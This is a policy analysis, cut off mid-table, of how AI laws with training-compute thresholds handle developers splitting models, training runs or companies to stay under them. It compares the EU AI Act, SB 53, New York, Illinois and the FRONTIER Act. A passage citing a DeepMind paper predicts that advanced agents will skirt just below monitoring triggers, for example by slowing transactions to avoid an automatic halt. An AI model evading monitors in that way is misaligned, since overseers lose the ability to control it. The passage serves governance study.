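# Rules against splitting AI models to stay under regulatory thresholds

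## Compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

Some AI laws apply only to large models, which they define by training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. The legal cut-off is called a compute threshold. If a model is above the threshold, its developer has duties such as assessing it for catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents, most or all of which don't apply to models below the threshold.

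Any rule with a threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. With AI, the worry is that developers will split what could be one regulated model, training run or company into parts that each fall below the threshold. A legislature could respond with an aggregation rule, which compares the combined total of the parts with the threshold. It could also pass an anti-circumvention clause, which denies legal effect to arrangements made to avoid the law, or penalises them. Whether AI laws need either one depends on what the threshold measures and how easily a developer can get under it.

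### Counting the operations

Training a model means running it on a huge body of data and repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, however fast they are performed, and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week, and in practice it would take more, since chips rarely run at full speed.

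Developers can also estimate the figure from the design of the model, before training starts. The usual rule for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes a prediction, and in about four more while the training software works out how to correct it. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on making such estimates. One of its examples, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

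6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That model is small by the standards of these laws. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The formula multiplies parameters by data, so halving both cuts compute to a quarter. The compute needed to train one model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore train four models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each.

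Not everyone agrees on which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning afterwards usually adds only about 1% to the compute, and they think re-measuring after every adjustment would be a heavy burden for little gain. But they also report that such later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Both the EU and California count later stages. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP might really be 1.04 × 10^25.

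### Where the thresholds sit, and why

The main ones are:

- EU AI Act, in force: more than 10^25 FLOP.
- California's SB 53, in force: more than 10^26 operations.
- The US FRONTIER Act, a pending bill: more than 10^26 operations.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the EU threshold in the text of the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026. A model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute that sets California's threshold. Governor Newsom signed that law on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same definition as California. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and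 the House referred it to committee that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is over the EU's threshold but under California's, so "sub-threshold" is meaningful only relative to a particular law.

Lawmakers use the number of operations as a proxy for capability because they want to reach the most capable models and need a test that a developer can apply before the model exists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the purpose of the EU threshold as "to capture the most advanced models". California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier of AI research while sparing smaller companies behind it.

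Compute is a fairly good basis for a regulatory threshold. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, points out that training is impossible without it, that a developer can estimate it in advance, and that an outsider can check it afterwards (cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour). Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at favourable 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. A university lab is therefore unlikely to exceed a threshold at that level by accident.

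Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Models trained with more compute have lower prediction error, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, good enough as an initial filter but not for deciding which safety measures a model needs. Some small models are clearly dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

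Heim and Koessler also see compute thresholds as advantageous because they are hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts the compute gets a weaker model, which is less of a concern. This is a good argument about one model, but they define a "model" as the weights (the trained parameters) and source code, and treat calls to other models as part of the wider "system". Their argument doesn't settle whether several weaker models working together can do what one stronger model does, which is the source of most of the difficulty with splitting.

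### Four forms of splitting

A developer can split in at least four ways:

1. In time. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, trains the same model further a few months later with another 6 × 10^25, and treats the two stages as separate runs.
2. Across computing accounts. A developer rents chips for one large run through five accounts at three cloud companies, so that no cloud company sees a run worth reporting.
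3. Across models. A developer trains a planning model, a programming model and a biology model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, and sells them as one product in which software passes every task to the model that suits it.
4. Across companies. Three firms with one owner each train one of those models, and a fourth firm combines them.

A developer that splits training over time or across accounts still ends up with a single model, whose total training compute is over 10^26 however it is recorded. A law that counts a model's whole training history therefore covers the staged run. Using five accounts hides the total without changing it, which matters most where a cloud company has its own reporting duties. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, would have created such duties for some foreign customers' training runs.

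Splitting across models is harder to address. In the example, none of the three models took more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 only if the three are counted together, and a regulator can't determine whether they should be by counting operations more carefully. Dividing the work among companies also raises the question of whether the duty falls on the firms that trained the models, their owner, or the integrator, who combines several models into one working system. It may also affect tests based on company size, such as the $500 million revenue threshold above which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

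Legal writers have anticipated some of this. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says thresholds are difficult to circumvent, but warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for compute. It cites proposals to monitor computing use below the threshold for signs of outsourcing or "structuring", a banking law term for splitting up cash transactions to avoid having them reported.

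Developers can stay under a threshold without splitting a model, and an aggregation rule would not prevent this. They can use better training methods, and the same article estimates that improvements in these methods have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. They can also use less compute in training and let the model use more each time it answers a question.

### Deliberate and ordinary splitting

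Most people who use several small models together aren't trying to stay under a threshold. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the best general model is too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses pick cheaper ones that are good enough and use routers (software that decides which model gets which request) to spread the work. They expect businesses to keep doing this even if the top models become much cheaper, because a specialised model may still cost slightly less.

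A company might answer customers' questions with one small model for billing, another for technical faults and a third for translation. This arrangement has the same structure as the three-model product above. Either one is deliberate splitting only if the developer chose it to avoid a legal duty. A clause based only on structure will cover the customer-service company, or at least make it calculate whether it exceeds the threshold. If the clause instead depends on the developer's reasons, enforcing it requires evidence of them, and a developer who is avoiding the law can nearly always cite cost or speed as well.

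It also isn't clear that a developer's reasons for splitting a model should matter. If three models together can help someone build a weapon, they can do so whether the developer split them to avoid SB 53 or to save money.

### Why safety researchers care about groups of models

Beyond evasion, Tomašev and colleagues raise the larger concern that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of AI agents (models that can use tools and act on tasks), none of which has general intelligence alone. They call this "patchwork AGI", and define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Safety research mostly assumes that AGI will arrive as one model from one developer, who can test it before release.

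The argument starts from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may reason at doctoral level on one problem and fail at a trivial one. Agents also become more specialized because they differ in the tools they can reach and the software around them, and people have a reason to keep building specialists because they are cheaper. Common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, then let agents find one another and hand over work. One example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce but no single member can. One agent takes the request and sends a second to find news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis in code, and the first writes up the result.

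If the group can do that across enough kinds of task, it becomes general. They think this could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work, possibly with no central coordinator. It might go unnoticed for a while, since nobody would be testing the network as a whole.

This is a hypothesis that rests on an economic argument. The paper reports no experiment in which a network becomes general, and part of its case is out of date. According to the paper, most models could complete only software tasks that take a human less than three hours, and newer models have passed that limit. As single models become more capable, there is less reason to expect a group of models to become general first. The argument about cost still holds, because people will keep combining cheap models as long as it saves them money.

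Their discussion of regulation is fairly general and doesn't cover legal thresholds for training compute. They want rules on liability for harm that a group of agents causes, and suggest company law as a precedent because it can hold a firm responsible as a single entity without identifying the employee at fault. They also propose safety and disclosure standards that are less strict for small firms, compulsory insurance for some agents, limits on the computing power any one group of agents can accumulate, and international coordination. They see an advantage in networks as well, because regulators may find it easier to monitor the traffic between agents than to understand the inside of one giant model.

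They come closest to the threshold problem when they discuss monitoring. They predict that advanced agents will learn to "skirt precisely below static thresholds", for instance by slowing their transactions to avoid triggering an automatic halt. They propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as in a financial audit. That may work for a monitoring system, but it would suit a statute poorly, because a developer has to know whether the law applies before spending $70 million.

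An anti-splitting clause would also miss much of what worries them. They note that a single developer who builds a modular system on purpose at least has the chance to put safeguards in. They stress the case of an unplanned network with many owners and no intention to avoid any law. A clause that requires proof of intent can't cover such a network, and one limited to companies under common ownership probably can't either. Even a rule that added up the training compute of every model in the network could produce a low total, because the agents may all be copies of one sub-threshold model, and a thousand copies take no more compute to train than one.

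A drafter has three questions to answer. The first is whether the law already covers splitting, since existing statutes add up compute across some training stages and some affiliates (companies under common control). The second is whether developers are likely to split models to avoid the law, since the parts may perform worse than the whole and the duties may cost little compared with training. The third is whether a clause against splitting would work, that is, whether a regulator could tell the evasive three-model product from the customer-service company and prove it.

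## What AI laws already count together

The main AI laws with compute thresholds all add up the compute that one developer uses on one model over time, but none adds up compute across separate models. The American laws also count affiliates together, but only to measure a company's revenue or spending, and only if the company has a model over the threshold.

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, but most of the law's duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a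 stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024.

### Later training by the same developer

SB 53's definitions, which CounselStack reproduces, cover training split into stages fairly well. They count the computing operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each therefore count as one model over the threshold.

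The definition has no time limit, so small updates accumulate too. If a model starts at 9.5 × 10^25 and its developer adds 10^24 every month, it passes the threshold in the sixth month.

California's SB 53 can also apply before a developer has used enough compute to cross the threshold. Its duties fall on "frontier developers", which includes anyone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. A developer who plans from the outset to cross the threshold over two stages of training is therefore covered during the first stage, while one who hasn't decided on a second stage is not yet covered. An internal training plan may be the only evidence of what the developer intended.

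New York and Illinois count the same way California does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act conforms to California's law on which models are covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's counting sentence almost word for word, but its definition of a frontier developer omits the words about intended compute.

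The FRONTIER Act makes one change to the formula, and drafters would do better to copy California's wording. The U.S. House of Representatives text uses "substantial modification" where California uses "material modifications", and defines it as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such a change may take no training compute. The definition also assumes that the model is already a frontier model, but the compute count is meant to determine whether it is. The bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue criteria, which might fix these problems.

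The EU's count is the broadest. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which under recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, anything that the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to a model after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

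### When another company continues the training

Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and Company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. Who, if anyone, has duties under SB 53?

The model probably qualifies as a frontier model, because that definition depends on how much compute went into the model, whoever supplied it, and the "preceding foundation model" need not be the developer's own. But a person is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specification. B has used 2 × 10^25. A has used 9 × 10^25 and didn't apply B's modifications. On this reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish or report anything about it.

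California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could argue that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specification for frontier models, which includes the original training run. If that reference brings in the whole counting rule, A's 9 × 10^25 counts toward B's total and B is covered. The narrow reading fits the words "the person has used" better, but the broad one avoids an odd result. Either company would take a risk by relying on its preferred reading, and a legislature that wants B covered should write that compute used by earlier developers counts.

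Affiliates could exploit the same gap, because SB 53 doesn't add up their compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent could do the same as A and B, unless a court decided that the parent was training the model.

Illinois law partly addresses this problem, perhaps by accident. Its Act defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so if A and B coordinate, they count as one person that has trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The phrase comes at the end of a long list of business forms and looks like boilerplate. The definitions don't explain what acting in concert means or how the members of a group would divide the duties. The phrase also wouldn't cover a case where B simply downloads weights that A has published, since the two aren't working together.

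Illinois legislators considered a more direct rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, would have relieved the original trainer of responsibility when an "unaffiliated person" creates a modified version. That person would have become the frontier developer if they met the definition for the modified version. The enacted definition contains neither sentence. The amendment wouldn't have settled whether B inherits A's compute, because B would still have had to meet the definition. But its limit to unaffiliated persons is worth keeping in any future clause, because it would have prevented a company from shedding responsibility by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

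Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model that poses systemic risk, that cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

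This is easier to apply than California's wording, but it also has a gap. In a version of the example scaled down to the EU threshold, A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 2 × 10^24. The finished model, at 1.1 × 10^25, is above the 10^25 threshold, but A's own model is below it, and B isn't a provider under the test because it added only 22% of the original compute.

A chain of companies could more than double a model's compute without any of them adding a third. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total reaches about 2.2 times the original (1.3^3 ≈ 2.2). The Commission calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion, which leaves it some room to act against an arranged chain. It can also attribute work to the original provider if another company did it on the provider's behalf. It is harder for the Commission to act against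 a chain of companies acting independently.

### Distilled and merged models

A developer can also move capability from one model to another by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training compute.

Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes two kinds of frontier model in the original version of the law. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from one of those, which didn't have to reach 10^26 operations itself.

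That rule appears to be gone, because the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article. If the new article covers the same models as California's law, as MultiState reports, it has no separate category for distilled models. A distilled model would count only if its own total training compute were above 10^26 operations.

New York's original Act identified the largest developers by their total compute spending on frontier models. This added separate models together, but only those already over the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test.

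The EU captures part of the cost of distillation through its rule on synthetic data. When a large model produces training text for a small one, the compute spent producing the text counts towards the small one. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher with a trillion parameters that writes a trillion tokens uses

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a fifth of the EU threshold. Going by the recital's wording, it doesn't include the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. The American definitions don't mention data generation. Their lists begin with "shall include" or "includes", so a regulator could argue that other compute counts too, but a developer could fairly object that it had no notice of this.

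A developer can merge several models into a new one by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, with almost no further training. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used for all the models that went into the merger, so two models of 6 × 10^24 each would produce a merged model of 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The American laws refer to "the original training run", in the singular, but a merged model has several. The merger could be called a material modification of one of the parent models, but merging itself uses hardly any compute, and it's unclear whether the other parents' training would count.

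### Affiliates count towards company size

SB 53 adds companies together only to decide whether a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

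SB 53's revenue rule stops a rich company from avoiding the revenue threshold by housing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales, but it does not add together the compute that different subsidiaries use. If three subsidiaries each train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, none of them is a frontier developer, so their combined revenue is irrelevant. The law also does not define "control". A majority owner clearly has it, but an investor that holds 30% of a lab and supplies all its chips might not.

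The FRONTIER Act measures size by spending as well as revenue. It looks back over 36 months and repeats the measurement on the first day of each month, so one quiet year wouldn't take a company out of a tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by one of the bill's sponsors, gives the two upper tiers:

- Large: combined revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending.
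- Very large: combined revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending.

A young lab with $200 million in revenue over that period and $3 billion in AI spending would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. An established company with $2 billion in annual revenue and a $300 million AI budget would be large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. Both examples assume the company has trained a model over the threshold.

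The bill's spending test adds up what a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, securing and evaluating AI of any kind, so spending on models below the threshold helps push the company into a higher tier. Like California's revenue test, though, it applies only to a company that already has a frontier model.

Its definition of an affiliate is seriously flawed because it omits the words "directly or indirectly". An entity is an affiliate if it "controls another entity through an intermediary", or if it is controlled by or under common control with another entity in the same way. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a lab outright with no holding company in between, so the parent's revenue and spending don't count towards the lab's tier. A court might reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates. But a company facing penalties of up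 to $1 million a day would have good reason to argue for it, and Congress could prevent this by copying California's definition.

### Evasion and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has no general anti-circumvention clause. It does have strong language against evasion in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would bind:

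- the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of either;
- anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted work.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would extend to versions of the model that someone fine-tunes, compresses or merges with another model. It would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations, which includes distillation. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to ten years in prison.

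These rules apply only if there is a frontier model to restrict, so a developer who stayed below 10^26 from the beginning would never be subject to an order. Still, Congress's drafters wrote rules in section 8 about affiliates, concerted action and derived models, and someone drafting an anti-splitting clause could borrow much of the wording. The phrase about acting in concert would also make up for the faulty definition of an affiliate, because it would bind a directly owned subsidiary that knowingly helped to break an order.

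The bill would let the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and decide whether "an increase is warranted". One factor in the review is progress in algorithmic efficiency, even though that is a reason for a lower threshold, which some people have proposed. This part of the 22 July draft also has some plain errors. For example, it refers to lettered subsections of section 2, although the definitions there are numbered.

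The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The bill would probably also block any state clause that extended those duties to developers of split models.

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session to amend it and wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over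 the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### The clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 came closer than any of these laws to a rule against using company structure for avoidance. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if both the companies had taken steps in designing their structure that purposely and unreasonably limited or avoided liability, and the resulting structure would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages.

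This would have mattered if a parent company had put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets, because a court could have made the parent pay. Courts can sometimes do this under ordinary company law, but it's difficult, and the clause would have specifically instructed them to do it.

SB 1047's provision on affiliates' shared liability would not have changed which models the law covered. A company that stayed below the threshold by spreading its compute among subsidiaries would have incurred no liability under SB 1047, so a court would have had none to share among them. To deal with splitting, a drafter would have to let courts combine the affiliates' compute as well as their liability.

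The bill did treat a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This is roughly the EU's one-third approach, with a fixed number instead of a fraction. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection wasn't based on either provision. SB 53 revived the compute threshold the following year without the clause on corporate formalities.

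### Five models in one product

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains five separate models, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP for each, and runs them as one product. The total training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois, none of the five is a frontier model, so the company is not a frontier developer and its revenue is irrelevant. Moving the models into five subsidiaries makes no difference. In Illinois the subsidiaries might count as one person acting in concert, but that person still hasn't trained any single model above 10^26. The result is the same under the FRONTIER Act. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the computing for all five models would cost about $105 million, so the company might not come near the bill's spending tests even if they applied.

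A regulator in California could argue that the whole five-model product is one "model". SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the product fits that definition. On this reading, its developer trained the model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

The argument is weak, though, because the counting rule refers to one original training run and the product had five. SB 53 also refers to frontier models being combined with other software, which suggests that the model and the larger product are different things. The argument is weaker still in Illinois, where the Act encourages but expressly doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. It isn't available in the EU, because the AI Act treats models as components of AI systems.

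The EU's rules cover the company more simply. Each of its five models uses three times the threshold of 10^25, so each counts as a model with systemic risk, and the company owes the duties for every one. To avoid this, it would have to spread the same compute over at least fifteen models. But like California, the EU doesn't add up compute across separate models. If the company trained five models with 3 × 10^24 each, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25, but no model would exceed the threshold, although the Commission can designate a model below it. If the company merged the five into a single set of weights, their combined compute would count toward the threshold.

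| Text | Status | Adds later training of one model | Adds separate models | Adds affiliates | Five models of 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Yes | No | Revenue only | Not covered |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Revenue only | Not covered |
| Illinois Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Revenue only, but a group acting in concert is one person | Not covered |
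| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Pending | Yes | Only their cost, to measure company size | Revenue and AI spending | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, including synthetic data | Only if merged | No, but work done on the provider's behalf counts | Each model covered separately |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Separate threshold for fine-tuning | No | Liability only, if the structure was meant to avoid it | Not covered |

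## How likely deliberate splitting is

Under the American laws, a company can train five models with 3 × 10^25 operations each and sell them as one product without taking on any duties. Few developers have a good reason to do this. Small models working together can't replace one large model on many hard tasks, SB 53's duties cost little compared with a training run, and a developer who wants to stay below 10^26 operations has easier ways than splitting. That could change, because California is considering much heavier duties.

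### What a developer loses by dividing the compute

Researchers call a language model's prediction error its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for loss. If the developer balances parameters and data well, the formula reduces to

L(C) = E + k × C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute and k is a constant. E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use the same exponent.

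Suppose a developer replaces one model with ten that each get a tenth of the compute. Each of the ten would have about 41% more avoidable loss (the second term of the formula) than the large model, since 10^0.15 ≈ 1.41. Averaging their predictions would remove some of this extra loss where the models make different mistakes. But models trained on much the same text make many of the same mistakes, and averaging can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

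It's hard to say what 41% more avoidable loss means in practice, so it helps to convert the loss of compute into time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who cuts compute tenfold falls back by

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. Each of the ten models is roughly as good as the large model the same money could have trained 15 months earlier. Splitting in two costs much less, about 11% more avoidable loss and five months.

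The formula assumes that all the models are trained on the same mix of text, but a developer who splits a model would probably train specialists. A small model with a tenth of the large model's compute does best with about a third of the parameters and a third of the text. If a tenth of the large model's text was code, a small model trained only on code would be trained on about three times as much code as the large one, provided that much good code exists. It might well match the large model at routine programming.

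Specialist models are less useful for work that crosses fields. Writing a program to simulate a new chemical process takes either one model that is good at both chemistry and programming or two models that can exchange enough information. The planning model must also be capable enough to divide the work sensibly, and it is below the threshold too.

Splitting a model can raise or lower running costs, which rise with the number of parameters in use. If ten models with about a third of the parameters each replace a large model, and a router sends each request to one of them, an answer costs about a third as much as before. If all ten work on every request, an answer costs more than three times as much, because together they have about 3.2 times as many parameters as the large model, and communication between them adds to the cost.

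### Experiments with groups of models

Groups of models can beat a stronger single model on some tests. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several openly available models answer the same request. Another round of models then improved the answers, and a last model wrote the final version. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday instructions, the group scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

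*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested where that gain came from by keeping the same procedure but drawing all the answers from the single best model. This did 6.6% better than the mixed group on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.8% better on average across tests of general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics. Mixing in other models added variety but lowered the average quality of the answers given to the last model. Much of the benefit of a group therefore seems to come from using more compute on each answer, which a developer can do with one model.

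Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked at how tasks differ. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on four benchmarks, in 180 configurations, and gave each the same computing budget. Results depended heavily on whether the team could divide up the work:

- On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent.
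- On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

Agents that worked independently also amplified errors about 17 times, compared with about four times when they had a coordinator. Once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task set, adding agents brought little benefit or did harm. Splitting therefore becomes less attractive as models improve, because single agents pass the 45% mark on more kinds of task.

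The experiment measured only the disadvantage of having to coordinate, and didn't compare teams of small models with a large one. A developer who splits a model would face that disadvantage and also have weaker team members.

The best evidence that separate training can work comes from *FlexOlmo* (2025). Shi and colleagues wanted to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. They started with a model trained on public text, trained separate expert modules on different datasets, and used a router to join them into a single model without training the parts together. They tested models of up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. The combined model did 41% better on average than the public model and about 10% better than earlier ways of merging models. It also beat a standard model of the same general type that had access to all the data and used the same training compute.

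This is evidence against the idea that splitting a model must greatly reduce its capability. However, every expert was built around the same starting model, so the parts weren't independent, and the models were far below any threshold. The method also produces a single merged model, and the EU would count all the compute used to build it.

None of these experiments compared ten models trained with 10^25 operations each with one model trained with 10^26. A regulator or an AI safety institute with enough compute could run that comparison at one hundredth of the scale. Tomašev and colleagues would expect the ten models to do better than the scaling formula implies, because they can work in parallel and get around limits such as how much text one model can read at once. That seems plausible for research and customer service, but less so for a long mathematical proof or a cyberattack in which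 each step depends on the last.

### Easier ways to stay under a threshold

A developer who wants strong capabilities for less training compute can choose from several methods that work on a single model. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of how much compute they save:

- Distillation. In one set of experiments, the best student models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute. Some reported savings are much larger: MiniMA, a student of a Llama 2 model, took about 50 times less.
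- Model expansion, which means training a small model and then enlarging it without starting again. This saves 20% to 76%.
- More compute for each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times more than usual when the model runs can make up for about 100 times less training compute.

The last method is too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it would suit someone who has a few hard questions. Distillation is cheap for a developer who can use another company's model as the teacher. A developer that trained its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations would still fall under SB 53, because training the teacher would already have made it a frontier developer.

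Reinforcement learning can also raise capability a lot after pre-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so it isn't a loophole in itself, but it lets a developer get a much more capable model from a run that stays below the threshold.

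Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, also points out that the thresholds predate changes in how models are trained. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning.

### What the developer gains and loses

Deliberate splitting makes financial sense if

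compliance cost saved > value of lost capability + extra running cost + legal risk + harm to reputation

Compliance with SB 53 is fairly cheap. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. It must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

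The law lets companies design their own risk management practices, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. Legislators also relaxed it before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Most serious developers would do some of this work without the law. Suppose the rest takes 20 people who cost $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That is a guess, and probably a high one for a company that already tests its models.

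A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that wants to train one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could train it and comply with the rules, train a slightly smaller model, or split the compute among five models. The table uses the scaling formula, the sixfold yearly efficiency gain and Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

| | One model of 1.5 × 10^26 | One model of 9.9 × 10^25 | Five models of 3 × 10^25 |
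|---|---|---|---|
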